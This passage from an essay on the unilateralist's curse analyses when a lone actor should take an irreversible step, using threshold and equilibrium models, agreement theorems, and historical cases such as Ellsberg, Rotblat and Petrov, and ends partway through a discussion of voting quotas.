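Before the user entered the codes in 2020, an account posing as an administrator had sent a message claiming that several people had to enter their codes to keep the page up. The user was mistaken about what the codes would do, which is different from weighing the same evidence as everyone else and reaching a more optimistic conclusion. A collective restraint has to withstand deception as well as honest disagreement, and each additional code holder was another person the hoaxer could try to deceive.

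Across the three years with fixed lists, 595 invitations led to one use of the codes. If each invited user independently had a one in 595 chance of entering them, a group of 270 would lose its page 36% of the time, even though each user would hold back 99.8% of the time. One event is far too little data to estimate the true rate, and some users presumably took part more than once.

The consequences were also mild, since the organisers could restore the page. Some users saw the exercise as a game, while others treated it as a serious test of trust and might have thought badly of anyone who failed it. This social pressure has no exact equivalent among rival states, which may admire a defector on their own side. The organisers also chose the code holders individually in the first three years. In 2022 they let the pool grow as the required score fell, so they no longer had a fixed list of people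 they had chosen to trust.

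## Deciding alone: how confident to be before acting

Someone who could take an irreversible step can't always ask the others what they think of it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help others prepare defences or help somebody build a weapon. A scientist who wanted outsiders' opinions on publishing would have to reveal the discovery, and may not know whether other laboratories have made it too. The scientist still has to decide, perhaps with no evidence of anyone else's opinion except that nobody has published.

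### Estimating the value if nobody else would act

Bidders face a similar problem when they try to avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than they think an item is worth. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the economist Robert Wilson worked out that they should reduce their bids more when they are more uncertain, and should bid even less or stay out of the auction if they know that others are better informed.

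According to Bostrom and colleagues, an actor in a unilateralist situation should estimate the step's value in the case where their choice is decisive, which is when everyone else would decline. The actor doesn't have to believe that the others really have declined, because the choice makes no difference if somebody else is going to act anyway. Someone able to block a step should suppose that everyone else wants to go ahead.

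To calculate how much caution this requires, Bostrom and colleagues assume that V itself follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Good and bad steps are therefore equally common, and the actors' errors are typically as large as the values they are trying to estimate. The errors are independent. Everyone knows all of this, knows how many actors there are, and uses the same action threshold T. The best threshold is the one that maximises

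∫ V × P(V) × [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV,

where P(V) is the prior probability density of V, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N estimates exceeds T. Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The table adds the solutions for ten and twenty.

| Actors (N) | Best threshold (T) | Confidence that the step is good, for an actor exactly at the threshold | Somebody takes a step with V = −1, naive rule | Somebody takes a step with V = −1, best threshold | Nobody takes a step with V = +1, best threshold |
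|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 65% | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 76% | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 86% | 82% | 6% | 3% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 90% | 97% | 4% | 1% |

The thresholds apply to an actor's raw estimate, before adjusting for the fact that most steps have a value fairly close to zero. After that adjustment, an actor whose estimate is 1 should expect the step to be worth about 0.5 and can be 76% confident that it is good. That would be enough to justify acting if no one else could act. But if three others would decline, the expected value falls to exactly zero, which is why 1 is the threshold for four actors. An actor with an estimate of 0.8 would expect a value of 0.4 on their own evidence but about −0.06 in the decisive case, where the other three decline, and so should hold back.

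These thresholds are only right if the other actors use them too. Suppose three of four actors follow the naive rule and act on any positive estimate. If all three decline, their estimates must all be negative, so the fourth should require an estimate of about 2.5 instead of 1. If the three were instead too timid ever to act, their inaction would be no evidence about the step, and the fourth could act on any positive estimate. A careful actor therefore needs to be more careful when the others are reckless, although one of them will probably act first.

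### Why the naive rule is not an equilibrium

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a simpler model to work out what rational actors would do when each has to anticipate the others. In the model, each of several researchers could publish the same risky paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each forms a private impression of whether the paper is good, and each impression has a probability p, above one half, of being correct. The researchers all want what is best for everyone, and publishing the paper if it is bad would be as serious a mistake as withholding it if it is good.

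The essay adapts its argument from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a study of juries that convict only if every juror votes to convict. Similarly, the paper in the essay's example stays unpublished only if every researcher holds back.

Suppose that all n researchers follow the naive rule, and consider one whose impression is favourable. Their choice matters only if the other n − 1 hold back, which under the naive rule means that all n − 1 have unfavourable impressions. The researcher's favourable impression cancels out one of these, because everyone's impressions are equally reliable. That leaves n − 2 unfavourable impressions with nothing to set against them, so the probability that the paper is good is

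1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)).

This probability is less than one half when there are at least three researchers. With 15 researchers and impressions that are 75% accurate, it is about one in 1.6 million. The researcher would do better to hold back, even with no direct information about what the others think. The naive rule therefore isn't an equilibrium, because a rational researcher would abandon it if everyone else followed it.

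A rule of never publishing isn't an equilibrium either. If everyone held back whatever their impression, nobody could learn anything about the paper from the others' silence. A researcher with a favourable impression could then be 75% confident that the paper was good, and ought to publish it.

The equilibrium lies in between. Researchers with unfavourable impressions hold back, and those with favourable ones publish with some probability a. For anyone to be willing to leave this to chance, publishing and holding back must be equally good in the decisive case, which requires

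p/(1 − p) × [(1 − ap)/(1 − a(1 − p))]^(n − 1) = 1.

The first factor is the odds that the paper is good according to the researcher's own impression. The fraction in square brackets compares how likely another researcher is to stay silent when the paper is good with how likely they are to stay silent when it is bad. With 15 researchers and 75% accuracy, a is about 15%. (They needn't roll dice. If they differed a little in how strong an impression they required before publishing, the effect could be much the same.)

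| Rule for 15 researchers with 75% accurate impressions | Somebody publishes a bad paper | Nobody publishes a good paper | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 98.7% | practically never | 49% |
| Equilibrium | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One researcher decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |

So the equilibrium is much better than the naive rule, but worse than letting one researcher decide and ignoring the other fourteen. Adding more researchers doesn't help. As their number grows, the chance that somebody publishes a bad paper approaches about 42%, and the chance that nobody publishes a good one approaches about 19%. If their impressions were 90% accurate, these figures would be 24% and 8%.

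The results also depend on how bad each mistake is. If publishing a bad paper did twice as much harm as withholding a good one, each researcher with a favourable impression would publish only about 6% of the time. The chance of a bad publication would fall to 19%, but the researchers would miss a good paper 52% of the time. If publishing a bad paper did at least three times as much harm, nobody would act on a 75% impression. When a mistake is irreversible, and therefore probably much worse than a delay, a rational actor may need far better evidence than anyone in this model has.

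### What this changes about the curse

A large enough group will almost certainly take a bad step if its members follow the naive rule. Bostrom and colleagues stated this condition explicitly, but *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticizes informal discussions for often omitting it. Rational actors with the same goal escape that near-certainty, but if they can't communicate, they may still make many mistakes, both by acting when they shouldn't and by holding back when they should act.

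The essay also suggests that Bostrom and colleagues were too generous in writing that the curse is lifted when actors are suitably rational. But they wrote this about actors who have all reached the same estimate, which would normally require them to know one another's opinions. They claim only that rational actors who can't communicate can "manage" the curse.

A threshold for acting works better when some people's evidence is much stronger than others'. In the model with normally distributed errors, a large group that uses the best threshold is less likely than a small one to take a bad step, and also less likely to miss a good one. Somebody in a large group will probably have a very high estimate when a step is good, but such estimates are rare when it is bad, so the threshold helps separate the two cases. In the researchers' model, nobody's impression is more than 75% reliable, so there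 is no especially well-informed person for the rule to pick out. Someone deciding alone should therefore ask whether their evidence is really exceptional, or whether they have merely interpreted ordinary evidence more favourably than others would.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers identical actors who can't communicate and must all use the same strategy. He proves that their best shared strategy is always an equilibrium. But if the strategy involves chance, as the fifteen researchers' does, a single actor could depart from it without making the expected outcome any worse. For example, one researcher could go back to publishing on every favourable impression. If all fifteen did so, they would publish a bad paper 98.7% of the time.

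### Rules that need no communication

Armstrong adds that actors with different roles could plausibly do better than actors who all follow the same strategy. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately silly example: the tallest person able to take the step does so if they think it is good, and everyone else holds back, so only one person's judgment matters. If the twenty nations in the climate story adopted a similar rule, such as leaving the decision to the nation with the highest mountain, the risk that a step with V = −1 is taken would fall from 97% to 16%. With five actors, Bostrom and colleagues find that the rule does almost as well as the best threshold.

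Letting the tallest person decide offers no protection if that person is biased, and height has nothing to do with good judgement. Choosing someone by a more relevant criterion, such as experience, would probably work better, but people could argue about who met it. Everyone also has to know who else is able to act, so the rule is no use to a scientist who can't tell which other laboratories have made the same discovery. Bostrom and colleagues think people are very unlikely to accept such a rule.

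They also propose that each actor imagine a majority vote among everyone able to take the step, and act only if they expect it to pass. If everyone predicted the others' votes correctly, this would remove the group's bias towards action. Even if people overestimate how many others share their opinion, it should restrain the most enthusiastic, provided they realise that they are unusually enthusiastic.

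Imagining how colleagues would vote helps only if the actor has evidence of their views beyond the actor's own impression, such as their past statements, their decisions in similar cases, or their failure to act when they had the chance. In the 15-person model, a researcher who has only their own favourable impression should expect each colleague to share it with a probability of 62.5%. They would therefore predict a majority in favour and publish, as they would under the naive rule.

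It may also be unclear what the imagined voters should know. Outsiders can't judge whether scientists should publish a way of making HIV airborne without learning what the scientists would publish. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking how the outsiders would vote if they knew the secret and were deciding whether to release it in the real world, where few people know it. The scientists would have to guess how strangers would react to information those strangers have never seen, and could easily imagine whichever result they preferred.

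### When the others are known to disagree

Sometimes an actor knows that others oppose a step but can't discuss it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem relevant to how much weight their opposition deserves. Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities without private evidence. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

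The proof starts from what is common knowledge between the two people, which leaves open several possibilities for the first person's private evidence. Since their probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q1, under every one of those possibilities. Averaging over the possibilities gives q1 again, so q1 is also the probability of the event given only what is common knowledge. The same argument for the second person gives q2. But two people with the same prior must assign the same probability given the same information, so q1 = q2.

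Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every degree of bias is equally likely at first. Two people each see one toss. The one who sees heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, they may need several rounds of announcements, but under the theorem they continue until they agree.

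If the nations in the climate story exchanged estimates in this way, none of them would remain a lone optimist. But a nation that can't consult the others can't take part in the rounds of announcements. Knowing each other's current opinions isn't enough to guarantee agreement. Aumann gives an example in which two people hold probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3 and still disagree even though each knows the other's number. The second person can't be sure that the first knows the second's number, so the disagreement isn't common knowledge.

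Mathematicians have since relaxed some of the conditions. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves versions that need only approximate common knowledge, and covers estimates of a quantity, such as V, as well as the probability of an event. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, derive an agreement theorem without the usual assumption of a common prior. But such results still require people to have something in common, because two people with no evidence who openly start from different probabilities have no reason to converge.

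This is the main difficulty in applying the theorem to real disagreements. Aumann himself observed that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He thought this might count against the idea that everyone has the same prior, but he noted that people may suspect each other of systematic biases in how they handle evidence.

Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that a different prior is harder to justify than it may seem, because people should also have reasonable beliefs about where their priors came from. A lone optimist who claims a different prior must believe that whatever produced it tracked the truth better than whatever produced other people's. Hanson considers a person who inherited a gene for optimism while their sister inherited one for pessimism. Which sibling gets which gene doesn't depend on whose outlook fits the facts, so this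 person has no grounds for thinking their own outlook more accurate. Someone who favors cooling the planet could therefore ask whether cooling would be any less beneficial if they had been born with a critic's temperament.

Differing priors do less to undermine the argument from the decisive case. Suppose one of the fifteen researchers was 99% sure the paper was good before anyone formed an impression. If the other fourteen followed the naive rule and all held back, that researcher should still put the chance that the paper was good at about one in 16,000. The conclusion would be much weaker if the others had been so opposed from the start that no favourable impression could have persuaded them to publish.

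### An order of steps for someone deciding alone

Few people could calculate an equilibrium before making a real decision, but the models do suggest a sensible order in which to proceed.

1. Look for mistakes in the case for acting. Check the inputs, estimate the value by a second method, and imagine that the step has gone badly and explain why.
2. Estimate how many others could take the step, including people who will soon be able to.
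3. Estimate how many of them have probably considered it, and why they held back.
4. Suppose that none of them will ever act, and estimate the value again. With four actors, someone whose own evidence makes them less than about 75% confident should probably stop here. With twenty, the figure is about 90%. Both should be higher if a mistake would do more harm than a missed opportunity.
5. If the step still looks good, ask what would be lost by waiting.

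*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* shows how much the first step could achieve. Suppose ten organisations each have a 10% chance of error, and checking their own reasoning reduces it to 7%. The chance that none of them errs rises from about 35% to 48%. If outside critics could reduce each organisation's chance of error further, to 3%, the chance that none errs would rise to 74%, so an actor who can't consult anyone gives up more than half of the possible improvement.

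The essay also applies the decisive case to timing. If an actor would take a step several years before anyone else, that is evidence that they would be acting too early, so they should lean towards acting later than they think best. A unilateralist situation resembles a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that the winner's curse is worse there than in an ordinary rising auction, where bidders learn from seeing others drop out. In both a Dutch auction and a unilateralist situation, the most eager participant ends the process before anyone else has revealed an opinion, while an actor who waits has a chance to hear other opinions first.

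### How this goes wrong

Actors often don't know how many others there are. If there are twenty, but each believes there are only four and uses a threshold of 1, somebody will take a step with V = −1 about 37% of the time, compared with 4% if they knew the true number. If there are four and each believes there are twenty, they will miss a step with V = +1 about 41% of the time, instead of 6%. A rough guess is still good enough, because the best threshold rises slowly in large groups. Going from ten actors to twenty adds only about a third of a standard deviation. When the step is irreversible, it is safer to guess too high.

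Overconfidence is harder to correct. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that people tend to favour their own ideas. It adds that acting alone is some evidence of being one of the less reliable actors, who would also be more likely to carry out the step badly. In the model of the fifteen researchers, even slight overconfidence could do a lot of damage. In equilibrium, a researcher with a favourable impression is indifferent between publishing and not publishing, so one who thought their own judgement even slightly better than everyone else's would always publish. If all fifteen thought this about themselves, and each expected the others to stay cautious, they would be no better off than under the naive rule.

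The most convenient mistake is to assume that nobody else has thought of the idea, because then their inaction is no evidence against it. Suppose each of the fourteen other researchers would publish if they had considered the idea and formed a favourable impression of it. The break-even point, from the equation for the researchers' equilibrium, is again about 15%. If each of them is more likely than that to have considered the idea, their silence outweighs a favourable impression that is 75% reliable. An idea that occurred to one specialist has often occurred to more than one in seven of the others, especially if it follows from published work they have all read.

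## When acting against the group is justified

Bostrom and colleagues concede that if one "backtests" their principle of conformity on history, it isn't at all clear that following it would have done more good than harm. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries were hostile and whose institutions tried to stop them. In their 2013 draft, they granted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop arguing that the earth goes round the sun.

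### The historical record

One reply to historical examples of lone action is that they may mislead, because people remember successful lone actors better than failed ones, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. But rare, extreme successes can outweigh many small failures. If nine lone acts out of ten each do 5 units of harm and the tenth does 100 units of good, someone who remembers only the tenth is wrong about the typical lone act but right that acting alone did more good than harm overall. The total could turn negative if some failures were also very large, as they could be when a step is irreversible.

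Their other reply is that the curse may have been useful because past societies suppressed dissent so strongly. The model supports this. If social pressure makes each of four actors underrate the value of acting by one standard deviation, and they follow the naive rule, somebody takes a harmful step (V = −1) about 9% of the time and nobody takes a beneficial one (V = +1) about 6% of the time. An unpressured group using the best threshold would have the same error rates. But if the pressured actors adopt that threshold too, they miss the beneficial step half the time, so conformity helps only when something else isn't already holding people back.

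Bostrom and colleagues suspect that little in science now counteracts the unilateralist's curse. Since the Enlightenment, scientists have won prizes for originality and for being first, so the curse may be a bigger risk today than ever.

In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (LessWrong, 2020), David Hornbein argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs, and that an undiscriminating principle of conformity would slow progress further. He says people still conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends, and societies still punish dissenters by imprisoning them or denying them funding and promotion. Above all, he says, it is hard to find a better way of doing anything. The two-box game is some evidence against him, since players in groups of four or more were too bold, but choosing box B did not expose them to the social and legal penalties he describes.

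His historical examples are weaker than his argument. Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis and Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery, but their opponents weren't fellow altruists who judged the same actions less valuable. Ignaz Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could try and then abandon.

In the comments on the essay, one reader argues that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't", because technology has entered a different phase. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same. The first reader answers that an inventor who kept the machine gun secret would have delayed it only slightly, whereas an invention today might end human history or carry humanity out of danger. The second points out that bronze, gunpowder and new trade routes also threatened the existing order, without really bad outcomes for humanity in general. That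 is only mildly reassuring, because few of those inventions could have destroyed humanity, and if one had, nobody would have survived to consider the evidence.

A further comment proposes a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." When forecasters who usually disagree reach the same conclusion, that conclusion deserves extra confidence, but a group gets this benefit only if its members feel free to think the group is wrong. Pressure to conform in opinion would therefore weaken the evidence the group needs to act well.

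### Where society already manages the curse

Armstrong accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Many cities could afford to cool the planet with aerosols, but he thinks one is very unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objects. States have learned to settle such questions through long, tedious negotiations, which also make them share what they know. More generally, institutions adapt to past problems, so individuals don't have to reason perfectly.

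He makes three exceptions, one of which is for tail risks, meaning small chances of extreme harm. When critics challenged scientists who were making influenza viruses more dangerous to study them, the scientists relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general appeals to the value of knowledge, all safeguards that evolved for ordinary research. There is also little data on tail risks, so people depend on models and their estimates vary more, which makes an extreme optimist more likely.

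Another exception is under-regulated areas. Governments in the 1920s were unable to detect the harm from leaded petrol, so its designer should have been much more careful. The last exception is new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance. Armstrong thinks large technology companies need to worry about this more than small ones, because they can reach a huge number of people at once, and a popular product is hard to ban afterwards even if it badly harms a minority. In 2016 he put future AI in all three categories.

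This is more useful than a general presumption for or against acting alone, but it assumes that an established institution is trying to solve the right problem. Government secrecy is old and heavily regulated, and it can protect officials from embarrassment as well as the public from harm.

### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, leaked a top-secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a difficult case for their principle. Most of his peers with access to the study presumably thought leaking it would not serve the common good, so if he had followed the principle by imagining a vote among them, he would have had to keep it secret.

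Few people could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since only 15 copies existed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Those people were also poorly placed to judge whether to leak. According to one comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, most of those who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed. They also had reason to fear prosecution. In a short summary titled *Pentagon Papers*, Ellsberg recalls facing twelve felony counts and a possible 115 years in prison. The court dismissed the charges because of the government's own crimes against him, which included a burglary of his psychoanalyst's office. The Miller Center's *The Pentagon Papers* describes that burglary as the first assignment of the "Plumbers", a secret White House unit.

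Fear makes silence less informative. Suppose the fifteen researchers faced punishment so severe that only one in twenty of those in favour would dare to publish. The silence of the other fourteen would then lower a researcher's confidence from 75% to only 68%, rather than almost to zero. A government that punishes leakers therefore also deprives potential leakers of a way to learn whether their colleagues agree with them.

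Ellsberg looked for other opinions and a more official route. *Pentagon Papers*, a chapter of his memoir, describes his attempts to get senators to release the study. William Fulbright asked him, "Isn't it after all only history?" George McGovern enthusiastically agreed to read it into the Senate record, then changed his mind within a week. Ellsberg's wife asked why he was so sure that he was right and they were wrong. He replied that he couldn't be sure, but that he alone had read the documents and so had to rely on his own judgement.

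This was a good reason to discount the senators' opinions, though not as good as he made it sound. Fulbright already had nearly all of the material and could have read it, and the people who wrote the study knew it at least as well as Ellsberg did. But the senators' refusals were only weak evidence that publication would be harmful, because releasing the study would have been politically risky for them.

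Nobody could undo the leak, but Ellsberg limited it. The National Security Archive reports that he refused to include four volumes on attempts to negotiate peace. University of Texas Press, which later published those volumes, notes that he conceded they were especially sensitive. He had less control over the rest. Neil Sheehan, the *New York Times* reporter who obtained the papers, had lied to him, according to The Intercept (2023). When courts stopped the first newspapers from publishing, Ellsberg gave copies to others, nineteen in all, any of which could continue the story.

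Waiting also had a drawback. Sixteen months passed between November 1969, when Ellsberg began giving Fulbright the study, and March 1971, when Sheehan had it. The invasions of Cambodia and Laos both took place in that time, though it is far from certain that publishing sooner would have prevented them. By Ellsberg's own account, Congress cut off combat funding in 1973 in an atmosphere created by revelations of White House crimes, including crimes against him. He could hardly have expected the president's staff to burgle a doctor's office, so the leak's eventual effect on the war is weak evidence of how well he had judged it beforehand.

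### Rotblat's disclosure and departure

Joseph Rotblat abandoned restraint over the atomic bomb in 1939 and tried to return to it in 1944. Before he told anyone in Britain that a bomb might be possible, he visited his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, in Poland. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he recalls that Wertenstein found no error in his rough calculations and said he wouldn't work on such a weapon himself, but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat took the idea to James Chadwick, the physicist he worked under in Liverpool.

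The relevant group was every physicist who could see what uranium fission made possible, and Rotblat didn't know who they were. He had read a German article that mentioned military uses, so he had reason to think that his silence wouldn't keep the idea from Germany. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, had independently begun work on the problem by 1940. Britain would therefore probably have started a bomb project without Rotblat, which reduces both the credit and the blame he deserves. He couldn't take back what he had told Chadwick, but their conversation was private, so the British government could still decide against building a bomb, and Germany learned nothing from it.

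Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that the Germans weren't working on a bomb, which removed his only reason for helping to build one. He was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, he lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Many wanted to see whether the theory worked, and some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. The majority, he thought, were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. Given these reasons, his colleagues' decision to stay was only slight evidence that he was wrong to leave.

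He also needed less evidence to leave than to disclose, because leaving imposed nothing on anyone else and he could have returned if he changed his mind. Leaving withdrew only his own labour, which is also why it didn't stop the bomb.

Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos might have had more effect if he had been free to explain it. The intelligence chief there had a thick file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union. Rotblat showed that the accusation was false, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, and he had to pretend he was leaving only out of worry for his wife in Poland. His colleagues, some of whom shared his doubts, never heard the argument that had persuaded him.

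### Petrov's false alarm

In the 1983 incident that Petrov Day commemorates, computers at a Soviet early-warning station indicated that five American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had instructions to rely on the computers and report an attack. Instead he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he says he was never certain and puts the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. The alert seemed suspiciously clear to him, and radar operators had told him they saw no missiles.

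Petrov believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm, so he would have lost a vote among them. But they would all have followed the same instructions and relied on the same computer, so their votes would have added little to what the screen already showed. The wider group included the radar operators, who had independent evidence, and at least three levels of command above the station.

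He also believed that nobody could have corrected his mistake if he had made one. Still, the two possible mistakes were very unequal. If the missiles were real, his report would have cost Soviet leaders some warning time but wouldn't have caused the attack. If they weren't real, reporting them might have started a nuclear war. At even odds, that is a strong reason to report a malfunction. (Specialists disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have launched anything before the first explosions, so he may not have saved the world, but he couldn't have known that.)

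Hornbein counts Petrov among history's beneficial unilateralists. Petrov did defy his instructions, but he did so to prevent an irreversible step. His example supports letting individuals stop a launch, but not letting them order one. LessWrong's Petrov Day button was meant to teach the same lesson.

### When the disagreement is about values

Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse does not apply when people's values differ, and gives Galileo's conflict with the Church as an example. The commenter thinks the curse is a greater concern in the effective altruism movement, whose members joined because they already had similar ideas of the common good.

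Being outnumbered on a question of values is no reason for self-doubt, but that doesn't entitle a lone actor to impose an irreversible step on everyone else. The others will have to live with the result, and each of them could claim the same right to act alone. Fairness can therefore be a reason to defer even when nobody has made a mistake.

The strength of the reason to defer to a group depends on whom the group leaves out. Tubman owed slaveholders no deference, because the enslaved people with the most at stake had no say. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote on Ellsberg's decision should perhaps have included outsiders, many of whom might have wanted him to publish. In another of their examples, including outsiders would instead favour restraint, because two of the three actors able to take a step support taking it, while nearly all of the millions of people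 it would affect are opposed.

Widening the vote in this way makes sense, but it is easy to abuse. An actor who is outvoted by colleagues can imagine a larger public that agrees, and the public can't object if the matter is secret. It would be more honest to decide whose votes count before guessing how they would vote.

### Criteria for an exception

The cases suggest when someone might reasonably act against the group, though none of the criteria is easy to apply to oneself.

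Acting alone is easiest to justify when it prevents an irreversible step, as with Petrov, or withdraws only the actor's own help, as with Rotblat's departure. But inaction can also cause irreversible harm. Someone who blocks a vaccine or a warning may think of it as restraint, even though people die as a result.

If the step does break restraint, the actor should have reason to think that the others oppose it for reasons other than their judgement of the common good. Ellsberg could point to the threat of prison and to colleagues who had helped make the policy. But actors may be tempted to dismiss any opponent this way, so they should also look for critics with nothing to lose. Rotblat had such a critic in Wertenstein, who leaned against working on the bomb.

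The actor should also have important evidence that the others lack, and should have tried to show it to them. Ellsberg spent more than a year trying to do this. How long an actor should try is debatable, and some information, such as a recipe for a weapon, is too dangerous to share.

Acting against the group is justified only if waiting would cause a specific harm, such as the wars that Ellsberg and Rotblat each had in mind. But people can be wrong about the urgency, as Rotblat turned out to be when he feared a German bomb.

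Someone who acts against the group should do no more than is needed to achieve their aim. Ellsberg withheld the negotiating volumes, and Rotblat spoke to one senior physicist instead of publishing. Even a small disclosure can grow, because whoever receives it can then act alone. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler, and by then he had no say in what the bomb was for.

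Ellsberg's willingness to go to prison is good evidence that he was sincere, which helps to rule out private gain. It is a less reliable guide to whether he was justified, because the actors in the model of the curse are all sincere and one of them still takes the bad step.

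## Deciding together: who votes and how many must agree

Actors who know of one another and can talk can hold a real vote instead of imagining how one would go. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that they promote a majority vote among everyone able to take the step, accept the result and urge others to accept it too. In their five-actor model, rules that need no communication do almost as well as a vote on average, but the gap can be much larger when nobody's evidence is very strong. If fifteen researchers with 75% accurate impressions vote on whether to publish a risky paper, the majority is wrong only about 1.7% of the time, compared with 30% when the same researchers decide separately, even if they are rational.

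How much a vote helps in practice depends on what the voters know, who they are, how many must agree, and whether the losers comply.

### Sharing information first

If the twenty nations in the climate story disagree only because one of them has a better forecast, sharing that forecast would settle the matter without a vote. Sharing estimates helps even when disagreement remains. When a step has V = −1, five actors deciding by majority vote approve it 3.1% of the time, but they would approve it only 1.3% of the time if they acted on the average of their estimates.

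The difference arises because a yes-or-no vote doesn't show how confident each voter is. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, point out that someone who is 51% sure casts the same vote as someone who is 99% sure. They show that a group with a common goal would generally do better if everyone reported a probability. If good and bad steps are equally common and people's evidence is independent, the group can multiply the odds. Suppose one scientist is 99% sure that a step is good, which is odds of 99 to 1, and two others each put the chance at 40%, or 2 to 3. The combined odds are 99 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44 to 1, so the step is about 98% likely to be good, although the group would vote two to one against it.

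The method's result is only as reliable as the first scientist's 99% estimate. Under the unilateralist's curse, the most enthusiastic actor is often the most mistaken, and multiplying odds would let one overconfident person outweigh everyone else. Ben-Yashar and Danziger find that honest reporting is an equilibrium when everyone has the same goal, but someone with a private stake would have reason to exaggerate. A majority vote is cruder but safer because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, it effectively follows the median estimate, so an extreme opinion counts no more than a mild one. A group that exchanges estimates and reasons before voting keeps much of the benefit of both methods.

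Sharing isn't always possible or safe, as the airborne HIV example showed. It can also make people's errors more alike. If all five voters rely on the same model or adviser, their five votes may be worth little more than one. People who have heard the same evidence still often disagree, so the group also needs a voting rule.

### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose giving a vote to everyone who can take the step and to nobody else. This rule is attractive mainly because it is often fairly easy to tell who these actors are.

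But the actors with the capability may not be a fair sample of opinion, because others may have chosen not to acquire it when they thought the step was a bad idea. Suppose twenty nations consider developing the means to cool the planet, cooling has V = −1, and only the nations that expect it to be beneficial go ahead. Typically, about three will. If those three then hold a vote, they will all be in favour, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation when it only reflects how they became voters. At least one nation will develop the capability 97% of the time, so a vote among the capable nations leaves the risk exactly as it is under the naive rule. A majority vote of all twenty would approve the cooling less than once in ten thousand times.

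So the electorate should at least include those who considered developing the capability and declined. Bostrom and colleagues also mention extending the vote to anyone competent to judge the step, or to everyone it would affect. Adding competent judges should make the group more accurate, while those affected would be included because they will have to live with the result.

Adding many poorly informed voters can make a decision less accurate. A majority of 1,001 people who are each right 51% of the time is wrong about 26% of the time, far more often than the fifteen researchers. If most people have been misled in the same way, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The moral argument still holds, because someone's claim to a say over the climate they live in doesn't depend on how well they can forecast it. One way to respect both accuracy and that claim is to ask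 a small, well-informed group what the step would do, and to ask representatives of those affected whether they accept it. The two questions aren't fully separate, because whoever describes the consequences can slant the description.

As with an imagined vote, the group should settle the electorate before it knows how people would vote.

### How many must agree

A unilateralist situation is in effect a vote in which one "yes" is enough. The table shows what happens when five actors need more than one "yes" to go ahead. Each votes "yes" if their own estimate of the step's value is positive.

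| Votes needed out of five | Group approves a step with V = −1 | Group approves a step with V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Requiring a second vote reduces the risk of a bad step the most, and the group misses almost no good steps as a result. Requiring a third still makes it miss few. Going from four votes to five lowers a risk that is already below 1%, but the group then misses more than half of the good steps.

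If both mistakes are equally bad, three votes is the best quota. It rises when a wrong step does more harm than a missed one. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the general rule, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give their own proof of it. For equally reliable voters the idea is simple. If each voter is right with probability p, every vote in favour multiplies the odds that the step is good by p/(1 − p), and every vote against divides them by the same amount. When good and bad steps are equally common, k favourable votes out of n therefore leave odds of

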